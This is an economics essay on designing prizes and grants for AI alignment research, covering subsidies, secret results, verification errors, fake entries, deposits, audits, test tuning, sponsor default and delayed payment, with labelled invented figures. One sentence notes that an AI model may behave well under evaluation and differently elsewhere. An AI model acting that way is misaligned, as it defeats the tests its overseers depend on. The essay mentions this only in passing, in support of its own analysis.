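Prizes and subsidies can work well together, as a simple calculation shows. A team's chance of winning again equals its share of the work, and this calculation ignores entry costs. With two teams and a budget of 400, a prize of 400 gets each team to do 100 worth of work, and the other 200 is rent. If the funder instead offers a prize of 267 and reimburses half of what each team spends, each does about 133 worth of work. The prize is smaller, but each dollar of it motivates twice as much work. The prize is still needed, because a team that had to pay half its own costs would do nothing without one.

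In this simple version, higher reimbursement rates always lead to more work, but only because the funder can check every expense. The argument fails if a team can bill for work it didn't do, just as it failed when hopeless applicants could pretend to carry out a project.

Sela and Minchuk reach a more qualified conclusion for contests in which each team privately knows how much winning is worth to it, so the funder has to offer every team the same subsidy terms. If each additional unit of work costs less than the one before, a small subsidy for work is better than adding the same money to the prize. If each additional unit costs more, neither a small subsidy for work nor a small increase in the prize is worthwhile. Research that needs expensive computers before it can start might fit the first case, while a small group already working long hours before a deadline probably fits the second.

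It is also unclear whether a funder should give more help to the weaker team or the stronger one. Fu and colleagues identify conditions that favour each. *Marginal Subsidies in Tullock Contests* studies contests where a team's chance of winning depends on how its effort compares with its rivals'. It finds that a funder who wants the most total effort should subsidise the weaker team when effort reliably decides the winner, and the stronger team when luck plays a large part. If judges often pick the wrong winner, as they might with alignment methods, this result favours helping the stronger team.

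### Hiding news of success

Halac and colleagues show that when nobody knows whether a problem can be solved, a funder who needs only one success may have a better chance of getting it by keeping the results secret and sharing the prize. In most contests, the organiser instead announces a winner as soon as there is one, which lets the other teams stop spending money.

In the simplest version of the model, two teams can each make one attempt per period for two periods. The funder chooses whether to announce a first-period success at once or keep it hidden until the end. It also chooses whether to give the whole prize to the first team to succeed or split it equally among all the teams that succeed.

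This example uses the shared idea from before, which has an even chance of working. If it works, each attempt has a 0.4 chance of success. Each attempt costs 100 and the prize is 1,000. Both teams make a first attempt under all four designs. The table shows the expected winnings from a second attempt for a team whose first attempt failed, assuming that a rival that failed also tries again. For the public contests, the figures assume that the rival did fail, since otherwise the funder would already have its result.

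| Contest | Expected winnings from a second attempt |
|---|---|
| Public, winner-take-all | 85 |
| Public, shared prize | 85 |
| Hidden, winner-take-all | 72 |
| Hidden, shared prize | 102 |

Only the hidden contest with a shared prize makes it worthwhile for both teams to try again. In a public contest, each team learns that the other has failed too, and lowers its estimate of the chance that the idea works from 50% to about 26%. A team that tried again alone could expect to win about 106, slightly more than its cost, but if both tried again, each could expect only 85, which is less than its cost.

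In a hidden contest, a team that has failed doesn't know whether its rival succeeded. The chance that it did is 15%. In that case the idea works, and another attempt is worth 200, because it has a 0.4 chance of winning half the prize. If the rival also failed, which has an 85% chance, another attempt is worth only 85. The average is 102, so the team keeps going. Sharing the prize is essential, because under winner-take-all a team can't win anything once its rival has succeeded.

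If one team tries again in the public contest, the overall chance of a success is 39.2%. The hidden contest with a shared prize raises it to 43.5%. But the teams then spend 92 more on average, and some of that is wasted because a rival has already succeeded. So the extra work is worthwhile overall only if a success is worth more than about 2,130. The case for the hidden contest is strongest when the result is worth much more than any prize the funder can afford. Halac and colleagues think this is likely for some medical innovations and scientific discoveries, and research to prevent rare disasters may be similar.

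They extend the result to any number of teams working continuously. Let λ be the rate at which a team working at full effort succeeds if the problem is solvable, w the prize, and c the cost of working at full effort. Among contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one:

- a public winner-take-all contest is best if λw/2 is less than c
- a hidden contest with a shared prize is best if λw/N is more than c, where N is the number of teams.

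In between, the funder should stay silent until n teams have succeeded and then announce that they have, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least c. Teams that hear nothing can still hope that only a few others have succeeded, and the announcement comes only when the prize would be split too many ways to justify further work.

In an article from Columbia Business School, Halac describes a different compromise, in which the contest starts with public results and a winner-take-all prize, then switches on a date set in advance to hidden results and a shared prize. The switch should come earlier when success is less likely.

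Secrecy helps only because one team's failure discourages the others. If everyone knows that the problem is solvable, or if the teams' ideas are unrelated, Halac and colleagues find that a public winner-take-all contest is best. Secrecy is also impossible if academic researchers publish as soon as they have a result, and the funder would then do better with winner-take-all.

### Getting teams to try different approaches

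Letina and Schmutzler study contests in which the difficulty is choosing an approach rather than working hard. One of their examples is the eighteenth-century Longitude Prize, for which some competitors tried to find a ship's position from the moon and others tried to build a clock that kept accurate time at sea. Nobody could have been sure in advance that the clock would win.

In their model, each possible approach is a point on a line from 0 to 1. One point is ideal, but nobody knows which. The closer a supplier's approach is to that point, the better its innovation. The suppliers compete in a deadline contest, which the economist Curtis Taylor calls a research tournament.

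If two suppliers compete for a fixed prize, both choose the middle of the line, because a supplier that moves away from it gives its rival more than half of the possibilities. Two shops on a street may both end up in the centre for the same reason. The funder would prefer the suppliers to spread out. If the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the best positions are a quarter and three-quarters of the way along.

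The best contest for the funder is a "bonus tournament" with a low price and a high price. After everyone has seen the results, each supplier chooses which price to ask for, and the funder buys whichever result offers the better value. A supplier can get the high price only if its result is much better than its rival's. That can't happen if both use the same approach, so each has a reason to choose a different one.

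Suppose, again with invented figures, that a result from the ideal approach is worth 1,000, that the value falls by 800 from one end of the line to the other, and that research costs each supplier 100. A fixed prize must be 200 to attract both suppliers. The three designs compare as follows.

| | Fixed prize of 200 | Bonus tournament with prices of 0 and 400 | Auction in which suppliers name any price |
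|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' positions | Both at 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Average value of the best result | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Funder's average payment | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Funder's average gain | 600 | 700 | 600 |

The auction also produces the right variety, but it pays the suppliers 100 in rent. The bonus tournament avoids this rent because a supplier whose result is only slightly better has to accept the low price.

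If research costs more than 100 in this example, the funder can add a subsidy so that both suppliers still take part. However, Letina and Schmutzler show that when the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere, any cost high enough to require this subsidy is also high enough that one supplier would be better than two. With only one supplier, though, the funder might not be able to make it work hard or choose the middle approach.

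The finding that a fixed prize produces no variety depends on there being two suppliers with the same beliefs. With more than three suppliers, a fixed prize produces some variety, though still too little. Letina and Schmutzler also expect some variety if the suppliers disagree about which approach is most promising. AI safety researchers disagree about this a great deal, so a fixed prize might work better for safety research than the model suggests. The bonus tournament also requires everyone to be able to see how good each result is, which is a much less reasonable assumption for two alignment methods than for two prototype aircraft in a fly-off.

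Suzuki (2010) finds that winner-take-all prizes can lead teams to take too much risk and can slow down problem solving, whereas prizes with milder competition lead to the right amount of risk and faster solutions.

### Duplicated work and withheld results

Teams that compete for a prize have a reason to keep useful discoveries from each other. A team that has solved part of a problem could save its rivals months of work by publishing, but this would also help them win. If it doesn't publish, the others may spend money rediscovering the same thing, or give up when they could have finished.

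Suppose a project has two steps and two teams compete for a prize of 600. One has completed the first step and the other has failed at it. The second step costs 50 to attempt and succeeds half the time. If the leading team keeps its result secret, it can expect to win 300. If it publishes, both teams attempt the second step, and its expected winnings fall to 225. So it will keep the result secret, even though publishing would raise the chance of a solution from 50% to 75%.

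The funder could offer an interim prize for the first step, on condition that the team publishes what it found. In this example, where a success is again worth 1,000 to the funder, an interim prize of 75 is just enough to make up for the team's loss. Alternatively, the funder could share the final prize between the team that finishes the project and the team that published the first step. Giving the first-step team a third of the final prize is just enough.

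| | Result stays secret | Interim prize of 75 for publishing | A third of the final prize for the published step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Leading team's expected winnings | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Other team's expected winnings | 0 | 225 | 150 |
| Funder's average gain | 200 | 225 | 300 |

Sharing the final prize costs the funder less, because the funder pays nothing unless someone finishes the project and pays less to a team that started from another's work. But the judges have to decide whether the winner used the published step, and the leading team has to trust them to decide fairly. With an interim prize, the judges have to decide whether unfinished work is real progress, which may be just as hard. Splitting the prize equally among the teams that finish, as in the hidden contest, wouldn't help, because the leading team would still lose money whenever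 its rival finished too.

A larger final prize makes secrecy more tempting. In this example, the interim prize has to be at least an eighth of the final one, so a funder that raises the final prize must also raise the interim prize. Grants largely avoid this problem, since a funder can require publication and a team keeps its grant if another team succeeds. The funder can also avoid paying two teams for the same work if it can spot the duplication in their proposals.

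Publishing partial results conflicts with the advice to keep a contest hidden. Halac and colleagues illustrate the conflict with patent law. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever could show they had invented something first, so inventors could delay filing and keep their work secret. It now gives the patent to the first to file, which encourages early disclosure. Economists usually see this as an advantage, because other inventors can build on what they read. Halac and colleagues add that the new rule may also discourage inventors who see that nobody else has filed and conclude the problem is too hard.

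In their main model, however, a success gives other teams nothing to build on. They also sketch a two-stage version, in which hiding results and sharing the prize can still be better under certain conditions. If a partial result would save the other teams a lot of work, a funder should probably pay for publication. If it would only show them whether others are making progress, the case for secrecy is stronger.

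## Models in which verification is costly or wrong

Most of the models so far assume that judges can tell whether a result is real. If judges make mistakes, a team can also submit something that only looks like a result. The prize then has to cover the cost of the research and also make real work pay better than faking. With a poor test, such a prize can cost the funder several times as much as the research.

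### The smallest prize that rewards real work

Suppose a funder offers a prize V. Real work costs c and succeeds with probability p, while a convincing fake costs e. Verification has a true-positive rate of a and a false-positive rate of b.

A team whose honest project fails will probably submit it anyway, since it has nothing to lose and the judges may accept it. A team that does real work therefore wins with probability pa + (1 − p)b, and its average gain is

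V[pa + (1 − p)b] − c.

A team that fakes gains Vb − e on average. Real work pays at least as well as faking only if

V ≥ (c − e) / [p(a − b)].

Here c − e is what a team saves by faking, and p(a − b) is how much real work improves its chance of winning. The required prize grows without limit as a and b get closer, and no prize is large enough if they are equal.

At the smallest prize that meets this condition, the funder's average payment to a team that does real work is

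(c − e)[1 + b / (p(a − b))].

In the running example, c is 100 and p is 0.2. Suppose a fake costs 10, and compare a sharp test with a blunt one. The figures are again invented.

| | Sharp test | Blunt test |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Smallest prize that rewards real work | 529 | 1,125 |
| Honest team's chance of winning | 22% | 38% |
| Funder's average payment | 116 | 428 |
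| Share of awards that go to real results | 82% | 37% |
| Honest team's average gain | 16 | 328 |

With perfect verification, the average payment was 100 and the team gained nothing. The sharp test adds a rent of 16, which a funder could accept. Under the blunt test, most awards go to failures, and the funder pays 428 for an attempt that produces 200 of value on average, so it would do better to offer no prize.

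False positives raise the average payment more than missed successes do. Starting from the sharp test, raising the false-positive rate b from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the average payment from 116 to 146, while lowering the true-positive rate a from 0.90 to 0.85 increases it only to 118. False positives have the larger effect because they can reward both fakers and the four in five honest projects that fail.

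A funder that cared only about incentives might therefore prefer a very strict test. If a were 0.6 and b 0.02, the average payment would fall to about 106, even though the judges would reject 40% of real results. But the funder may be unable to use the results it rejects. In that case, its average gain is about 15 with the strict test and 64 with the sharp one.

The same error rates are also worse for more ambitious research, which succeeds less often. If honest work succeeded one time in twenty instead of one in five, the sharp test would need a prize of about 2,118 and an average payment of 196. Slightly fewer than half the awards would go to real results, because the 5% false-positive rate would be as high as the success rate.

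A funder could reduce the rent by making fakes more expensive, for example by requiring working code, complete data or a live demonstration. If a convincing fake cost 23, a prize of only 455 would be enough under the sharp test, and the average payment would fall back to 100. Raising the cost of a fake further would save nothing, because the prize must still cover the cost of real work. Under the blunt test, a fake would have to cost about 79 before the rent disappeared.

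### The same project on a grant

Researchers can cheat on a grant by taking the money and not doing the work. If a grant costs the funder 110, including monitoring, and 70% of grants fund honest work, the funder pays 110 / 0.7, or about 157, per honest project.

The prize costs 116 under the sharp test, plus the cost of verification. Every team submits something, so the funder has to check one entry per attempt. The prize is cheaper than the grant if checking an entry costs less than about 41. Under the blunt test, the prize costs 428 before verification, and the grant is much cheaper.

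These comparisons depend on the share of grants that go to honest work. If the share were 95%, a grant would cost about 116 per honest project, and the sharp test would have no advantage even if it were free. A prize judged by the blunt test would become cheaper than a grant only if the share fell to about a quarter. The comparisons also depend on the chance of success, because a lower chance makes the prize more expensive but doesn't change the cost of a grant per honest project. If the chance is below about 8%, the grant is cheaper than the prize even with a free sharp test.

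The comparison covers only the price of an honest attempt. A funder that gives grants still has to decide which results to rely on, and may pay for the same checks. But a mistake in those checks doesn't change what the funder pays the team, so the team has no reason to exploit it. With either kind of funding, a funder might also wait until a better test exists.

### Entry fees and deposits

The condition on V gives capable teams a reason to be honest, but people who can't do the research may still enter. Under the sharp test, a faker who spends 10 can expect to win about 26 from a prize of 529. If the funder pays every entry that passes, four fakers for each honest team would add about 106 to its average payment, and the funder would have to check five times as many entries. The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, warn that a prize much larger than the cost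 of competing can draw too many contestants and raise the cost of reviewing them. They mention entry fees as one way to limit that cost.

At a prize of 529, honest teams and fakers do equally well, so a fee alone can't deter fakers without also deterring honest teams. The funder also has to raise the prize. At 600, honest teams earn an average of 32 before the fee and fakers earn 20, so any fee between those amounts deters fakers and still leaves honest teams a profit. With a fee of 32, the funder's average payment minus the fee is 100, the same as with perfect verification.

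In principle, a fee can make even the blunt test work. At a prize of 1,200, real work earns an average of 356 before the fee and faking earns 350, so a fee of 355 would keep out the fakers. But an honest team would have to risk 455, including the 100 that the work costs, for a 38% chance of winning, and the funder would have to set the fee within the narrow range between 350 and 356.

The fee mainly excludes teams with little money. Under the sharp test, a team with the logarithmic utility used earlier would need savings of about 730 to compete for a prize of 600 without a fee, and about 2,600 with a fee of 21. A small independent research group might not have that much, while a rich team with unjustified faith in its own method would pay the fee.

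The fee also keeps out teams whose real work is somewhat less likely to succeed, but not all of this is a loss, because some of these teams would have faked their results without the fee. At a prize of 600, a team with a 0.15 chance of success would earn only 6.5 from real work, compared with 20 from faking.

A deposit is gentler than a fee if the funder keeps it only when an entry fails verification. A team whose project has failed can then say so and get its money back. Submitting the failure anyway would win V with probability b and lose the deposit D with probability 1 − b, so the team will admit failure if

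D ≥ bV / (1 − b).

Under the sharp test, a prize of 559 with a deposit of 30 meets this condition and covers the cost of real work. Only one team in five then submits anything, and every award goes to a real result. The funder pays 100 on average and has far fewer entries to check, so the prize now beats the grant as long as a check costs less than about 285. The blunt test requires a prize of 875 and a deposit of 375, which a team with a real result would lose three times in ten.

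A deposit works only if teams know whether their own results are real. A team may believe in its new alignment method and be wrong. The deposit might then deter a careful team that admits its doubts but not an overconfident one.

A funder may also have to pay before it can verify anything. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models a sponsor that awards a prize based on contestants' claims and can impose only a limited penalty if the winner's claim later proves false. With many contestants, the sponsor does best to shortlist everyone above a threshold, add a fraction of those below it, and choose the winner at random from the shortlist. Presumably the weaker contestants need some chance of winning honestly, or they would have nothing to lose by lying. With few contestants, the highest claim wins, but the sponsor limits how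 high or low a claim can be. A funder that can't punish false claims severely is therefore less able to pick the best team.

### Checking only some of the claims

Economists studied costly verification long before they applied it to research contests. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, models two parties, such as an investor and a firm or an insurer and a customer, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can't see. They agree in advance on how much one will pay the other and when the informed party will be audited. An audit costs money but always reveals the true income.

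Without an audit, the payment can't depend on anything that only one party knows, because that party would report whatever left it with the most money. A research funder that never checks results must therefore pay the same amount whatever the team reports, which makes the payment a grant.

Townsend finds that the parties should audit only reports of low income. A firm pays a fixed sum when it does well, and if it says it can't, it goes through a costly audit and pays less. Ordinary debt and bankruptcy work in much the same way. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since the customer covers small losses and the insurer has to check claims only for large ones. In both cases, the audits check reports that would financially benefit the party making them. A research team gains by reporting success, so a funder should check reported successes and accept reported failures without an audit.

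A funder may not have to check every result. In Townsend's two-outcome example, a firm that lies about its income loses everything if an audit catches it. Certain detection is more than enough to deter lying, so the parties can save money by auditing some reports at random. Townsend regards this as a major criticism of the simpler scheme without random audits. If the penalty could be made severe enough, the chance of an audit could be close to zero, though not zero. Townsend notes that tax authorities and bank regulators both use some randomness in their audits.

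A funder can check fewer claims if it raises the penalty for false ones. Suppose the prize is 500, each claimant pays a deposit D, and checks are perfect. A false claim earns 500 if the funder doesn't check it and loses the deposit if it does. If faking a result costs nothing, the funder deters false claims by checking a fraction 500 / (500 + D) of all claims.

| Deposit | Share of claims the funder must check |
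|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 20% |

Severe penalties are harder to defend when the checks can err. With a deposit of 2,000 and a true-positive rate of 0.9, a team with a real result would have a 2% chance of losing its deposit. With a rate of 0.7, the chance would be 6% and the average loss 120, more than the whole project costs. Random audits therefore suit results that are expensive to check but hard to misjudge, such as a long proof or a large experiment that somebody can repeat exactly.

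### Deciding which applicant to check

Verification also matters before any research begins, when a funder can investigate what grant applicants claim about their prospects. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a funder with one grant to give and several applicants who all want it. Each applicant knows how valuable its project would be to the funder. The funder can find out for certain by paying for a check, but it can't charge the applicants anything. Ben-Porath and colleagues remark that it would be odd for a funding agency to ask researchers to pay for grants.

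"Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification" (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) proves that the funder should choose a favoured applicant and a threshold in advance. The funder then subtracts the cost of checking each applicant from the value that applicant claims. If no other applicant's net value is above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant and the funder checks no one. Otherwise the funder checks the applicant with the highest net value and gives them the grant if their claim is true.

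No applicant gains by exaggerating under these rules. An applicant who isn't favoured can win only after a check. The favoured applicant wins without a check, whatever it says about itself, if all the others are below the threshold. Otherwise, it has to pass a check to win.

The threshold comes from comparing a blind choice with an informed one. Let t be the value of the favoured applicant's project, which the funder doesn't know, and k the cost of checking it. The funder finds the number t* for which

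E(t) = E[max(t, t*)] − k,

where E means the average. The threshold is then t* − k.

As an invented example, suppose two applicants each have a project worth anything from 0 to 400 to the funder, with all values equally likely, and a check costs 50. Then t* is 200, so the funder gives the grant to the favoured applicant without a check unless the other claims a value above 200, which happens half the time. The funder's average gain, before subtracting the grant, is 233, compared with 200 from choosing at random and 217 from always checking the higher claim.

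All else equal, the funder should favour the applicant who is most expensive to check, because the favoured applicant is checked least often. It should also favour applicants whose prospects are better or less uncertain. This is a good reason to renew a familiar team's grant unless a newcomer makes a strong case, even though doing so looks like favouritism. However, the favoured applicant may still be unlikely to win. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, it wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival is very cheap to check and nearly always exceeds the threshold.

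*A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak et al., 2022) studies a funder that doesn't know how applicants' values are distributed, which is closer to the position of a funder in a new field. Ben-Porath and colleagues' main result depends on checks that reveal the truth, but a panel that interviews alignment researchers about an untested idea learns much less.

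### Work aimed at the test

Faking is an extreme case of a more common problem, in which a team does real work but directs it at whatever the judges measure. According to Rietzke and Chen, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed workers with several tasks, for whom more effort on one leaves less for the others. A stronger reward for one task then draws effort away from the rest, and a fixed wage may be better than performance pay. Baker (1992) showed that performance pay may need to be weaker when the available measures are only loosely related to what the employer wants.

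This is consistent with the formula for V, which requires a larger prize when the test is worse. The formula gives the prize needed to make real work pay better than a cheap fake that is less likely to pass. As the prize grows, the advantage of real work grows with it, while the saving from faking stays the same. If the alternative to real work is *more* likely to pass, a larger prize makes real work less attractive by comparison.

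Suppose, as in an earlier version of the running example, that a grant has paid for equipment costing 60, and that another 40 of hidden effort would raise the chance of a real success from 0.05 to 0.2. The team could instead spend the 40 on tuning its entry to the sharp test, which would raise the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.25 without improving the research. Research effort adds about 0.13 to the team's chance of winning and tuning adds 0.19, so a team that cares only about money will not choose the research, however large the prize.

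A team that also cares about the result might do the research. If a real success is worth 100 to the team apart from the prize, the funder has to set the prize in a narrow range, between about 196 and 240. With a smaller prize, the research isn't worth the 40 it costs, and with a larger one, the team does better by tuning. If a real success is worth 300 to the team, it will do the research with no prize, but a prize above 720 would make it switch to tuning.

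So a grant can produce better work than a prize when a team is already motivated and the test is easy to tune for. Many alignment researchers are probably already motivated, and many alignment tests are probably easy to tune for, since a model that behaves well under evaluation may behave differently elsewhere. The argument doesn't apply if the tasks support each other. Rietzke and Chen point out that a stronger reward for one task then increases effort on the others. For example, a prize for reproducible code might also improve the experiments behind it.

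A funder can reduce tuning to the test by keeping part of it secret or by writing it after the entries arrive. Either way, teams have to trust the funder, because they can't see in advance what their entries will have to pass.

### A sponsor that denies success

The funder can also cheat. Once a team has published its result, the funder may be able to use it without paying, and if the criteria are vague, it can claim that the result fell short. Ding and Wolfstetter (2009) recall in *Prizes and Lemons* that astronomers dominated the committee for the Longitude Prize, pursued their own agenda, and tried to withhold the money from the clockmaker John Harrison.

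Even a well-intentioned sponsor can break a promise. *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) argues that prize rules have to be flexible because research goals change unpredictably, and that this flexibility makes it hard for a sponsor to commit credibly to paying. In the contest it describes, the goal seemed to change, and competitors worried that the organisers were applying the rules unevenly.

Courts offer contestants some protection. In 2017 CHIME, a US association of health-care information executives, cancelled a $1 million challenge after naming finalists. Its rules allowed it to cancel at any time for any reason, but according to LexBlog, a court let one finalist, Braithwaite, pursue a claim for breach of contract because every contract carries a duty of good faith. The court decided only whether he had a case to argue, and it would be much harder for a court to decide whether an alignment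 method works.

Teams that expect a sponsor to cheat will want a larger prize. If they think the sponsor will reject one in five real successes out of self-interest, a prize of 500 has to rise to 625. The sponsor's average payment is still 100, so the sponsor saves no money by having a reputation for refusing to pay, and it loses any team unwilling to take the extra risk.

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, proposes a contest with a deadline and a fixed prize for cases where no court can verify the results. The sponsor has to pay somebody, so it gains nothing by denying that the research succeeded, and a court can easily check whether it has paid. Taylor also finds that the sponsor should restrict entry, because each researcher works less as the number of contestants rises.

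This solution is expensive when success is rare. Suppose two teams in the running example compete for a prize that the sponsor must pay even if both fail. The judges can always tell a real result from a failure, but they choose at random between two failures. If both teams work, there is a 64% chance that neither succeeds and the sponsor pays for a failure. Each team wins half the time if both work, but a team that fakes while its rival works still wins 40% of the time. Real work therefore raises a team's chance of winning by only 10 percentage points, so the prize must be at least 900 to cover the extra 90 that real work costs. With perfect verification, a trustworthy sponsor could attract two teams with a prize of 556 and would pay nothing if both failed.

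An entry fee of 350 from each team would recover the extra cost, but a losing team would then lose 450 in total. The mandatory prize is cheaper when results vary in quality and the best of several is nearly always useful, as with competing designs for a monitoring tool. It is much less suited to a problem that teams either solve or don't.

### When the best entrant stays away

Ding and Wolfstetter raise a different objection, that a team with an excellent result may keep it out of the contest. If the result is worth far more than the prize, the team can bypass the contest and ask the sponsor for a better price. Only the weaker results, the "lemons" of their title, then reach the judges. The sponsor could prevent this by refusing to bargain with any team that bypassed the contest, but few sponsors would turn down an excellent result.

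In the 1860s Phelan & Collander offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. The offer prompted John Wesley Hyatt to develop celluloid, but he patented it in 1869 instead of claiming the prize. He could then license it for other products, including film and dental plates.

In Ding and Wolfstetter's model, two teams each produce one result of random quality, and only the sponsor has any use for the results. Each team sees the quality of its own result and then decides whether to enter the contest. If a team stays out and has the better result, it splits the gain from a sale equally with the sponsor. The table applies their formulas to results worth from 0 to 1,000, with all values equally likely, and a research cost of 100 per team.

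| Sponsor's position | Prize | Results that teams withhold | Sponsor's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can refuse to bargain | 200 | None | 467 |
| Can't refuse, tolerates some withholding | 62.5 | Those worth more than 500 | 432 |
| Can't refuse, pays enough to prevent withholding | 250 | None | 417 |
| Can't refuse, charges an entry fee of 87.5 | 375 | None | 467 |

Without an entry fee, the sponsor does slightly better by offering a small prize and bargaining for the best results than by preventing all withholding. With a fee, it can offer a prize large enough to attract every result and recover the excess from both teams. With these figures, the fee removes the whole cost of being unable to refuse. The fee has the same drawback as when it was used against fakes, since each team must risk 187.5 instead of 100.

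The objection also affects the choice between a fixed prize and the kind of auction Che and Gale recommend for many contests, in which teams name their own prices. Ding and Wolfstetter find that when the sponsor can't refuse to bargain but can combine the prize with an entry fee, the best fixed prize earns it at least as much as the best auction, and sometimes more. A fixed prize without a fee can earn more or less than an auction with one. With the figures in the table, the fixed prize earns the sponsor 432 and the auction earns 467.

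Withholding is probably a small risk for research that teams would publish anyway or that only a charity would buy. The risk is greater for results with commercial uses. A team that develops a cheap and reliable monitoring system may prefer to sell it to AI companies, just as Hyatt preferred to sell celluloid. A safety prize would then attract mostly the systems that companies didn't want.

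## When to pay: before, at once or years later

The prizes so far have arrived as soon as the work was done. In practice the judges may need years, and a team that spends 100 today has to manage without that money until they decide. Its cost of capital is the yearly return that it must pay a lender, or that it gives up by not using its savings elsewhere. If that cost is k, a team that waits T years needs a prize (1 + k)^T times as large. Meanwhile the funder can invest at its own return, r. A prize that would have been V without any delay therefore costs the funder

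V × [(1 + k) / (1 + r)]^T

in today's money.

In the running example, the sharp test required a prize of 529. The table uses invented rates to show what happens if that prize is paid after three years.

| | Teams' capital costs 30%, funder earns 10% | Both rates are 10% | Teams' capital costs 10%, funder earns 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the funder must promise | 1,162 | 704 | 704 |
| Cost of that prize in today's money | 873 | 529 | 320 |
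| Average payment per honest team, in today's money | 192 | 116 | 71 |

An honest project cost 157 under a grant. If the funder earns 10%, a delayed prize costs less only when teams can raise capital at less than about 21% a year, excluding the cost of any checks.

### Do high returns favour later prizes?

Delaney argues that when investment returns are very high, paying a prize later is far better than paying grants now, and that the gain could easily be more than twofold. Money that earns 30% a year grows 2.2-fold in three years. But a reader replied that waiting helps only if the funder expects a higher return than the team does. If everyone can double their money in a year, a team values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, so the prize has to double too.

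Delaying a prize saves the funder nothing if its annual return equals the teams' cost of capital, because the two rates cancel. To halve the cost of a prize by paying it three years later, the funder would have to earn about 39% a year while the teams' capital cost only 10%.

Philanthropists may well earn higher returns than researchers, since they have better investment opportunities and can take more risk. However, a team has to consider the cost of financing this project, which can be much higher than the return on its savings. A university laboratory that draws on reserves in an index fund might give up 7% a year, while a three-person group with no reserves might find no lender at any interest rate. Delaney's argument therefore works for teams that are already well funded, and he acknowledges that other innovators may be too poor to pursue a prize.

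Some donors also have reason to pay late because they can't pay yet. The AI company Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An employee who can't make a large grant today for that reason can still promise a prize.

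A funder can also combine a grant with a prize so that less of the money is delayed. With perfect verification, a grant of 47 and a prize of 267 gave a team the same reason to work as a prize of 500. If the prize comes three years late, teams' capital costs 30% and the funder earns 10%, the combination costs an average of 135 in today's money, compared with 165 for the prize alone.

### Waiting for a better test

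Waiting can still be worthwhile if the judges will know more later. If teams' capital costs 30% a year and the funder earns 10%, using the sharp test in three years costs the funder an average of 192 in today's money, compared with 428 for using the blunt test now. Waiting remains cheaper until teams' capital costs about 70% a year. But if the sharp test took eight years to arrive, the average cost would be 443, slightly more than using the blunt test now.

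The teams also have to believe the test will improve, because they decide whether to do real work before they see the better one. Suppose they think there is only an even chance of a sharp test in three years, and expect the judges to use the blunt one otherwise. Even if both sides have the same cost of capital, the prize then has to be worth 720 in today's money instead of 529. If the teams are right about the odds, the average payment rises from 116 to 216.

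Delaney adds that advanced AI may later do much of the judging, which would save the time of human experts who now evaluate grant applications. Suppose checking an entry costs 60 today but would cost 10 in three years. With equal rates of 10%, the prize including the check would fall from 176 to about 124, making it cheaper than the grant. This saving depends on AI judges being trustworthy, which a funder of alignment research can't assume because the research is supposed to help establish it.

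Paying for research late doesn't have to delay its benefits. A company can try out a new monitoring tool as soon as a team publishes it, even if the funder hasn't decided whether it deserves a prize. But if nobody dares to use an alignment method without a good test, its benefits have to wait for the test result, just as the payment does.

In the example, the sharp test accepts real results worth 180 on average. If the funder can't use them for three years, they are worth 135 today at a 10% return. With equal rates, the average payment is 116, so the funder gains 19. If companies deployed powerful systems during those three years, the method would become useless, but the funder would still owe the prize. If the chance of this is more than about 14%, the funder loses on average. A late verdict is therefore a poor choice for research that developers need soon, unless they can use the research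 before the verdict.

### Funders that fail or change their minds

A long delay also gives the funder time to go bankrupt, lose interest or replace its staff. Suppose teams think there is a 10% chance each year that the promise will lapse. They then see a 73% chance that it will survive three years, so the prize must rise from 529 to 726 in today's money, even if both sides have the same cost of capital. A funder that does keep its promise then pays an average of 160 instead of 116.

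This has already happened to people trying to fund AI alignment research after the fact. In *Retroactive funding for alignment*, an online discussion, a founder of Impact Markets recalls trying for about two years to set up such a system. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the team couldn't find anyone willing to pay. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, also had an AI competition, which is now defunct. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a later competition as its spiritual successor, but entrants can't count on another funder taking over.

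Delaney recommends setting up a prize through a reputable body with a very low risk of bankruptcy. This conflicts with his argument about high returns, which usually come from risky investments. When the funder earned 30% and teams' capital cost 10%, the delayed prize cost 320 in today's money. If the funder has to keep the money in safe bonds that earn 4%, the same prize costs 626, more than the 529 it would cost to pay at once. A funder could put only part of the money in bonds, but teams would then bear some of the risk and ask for a larger prize.

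### Borrowing against a future prize

If a team can't afford to wait for the prize, an investor might fund the research in return for a share of it. An ordinary loan wouldn't work well because a team that loses usually can't repay it. Under the sharp test an honest team wins 22% of the time, so an investor who gives each team 100 needs about 455 from each winner, in today's money, to break even.

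The team also needs a reason to spend the investor's money on research, because it could spend 10 on a fake and keep the other 90. To make real work pay better than this, the team's own share of the prize must be worth 529. The whole prize must then be worth 984, which raises the average payment to 216. That is more than a grant costs, because the funder has to repay the investor and also reward the team for not diverting the money.

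If the investor can watch the spending and prevent fakes, a prize of 455 is enough and the average payment falls to 100. So investors help most when they can monitor teams better than the funder can. A specialist who knows the researchers and visits every month might be able to do this.

Investors would probably stay away if they couldn't judge the teams, found the prize criteria vague, or doubted that the funder would pay. Spreading money across several teams reduces the risk only if those teams don't all rely on the same idea.

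### Deadlines, open goals and interim payments

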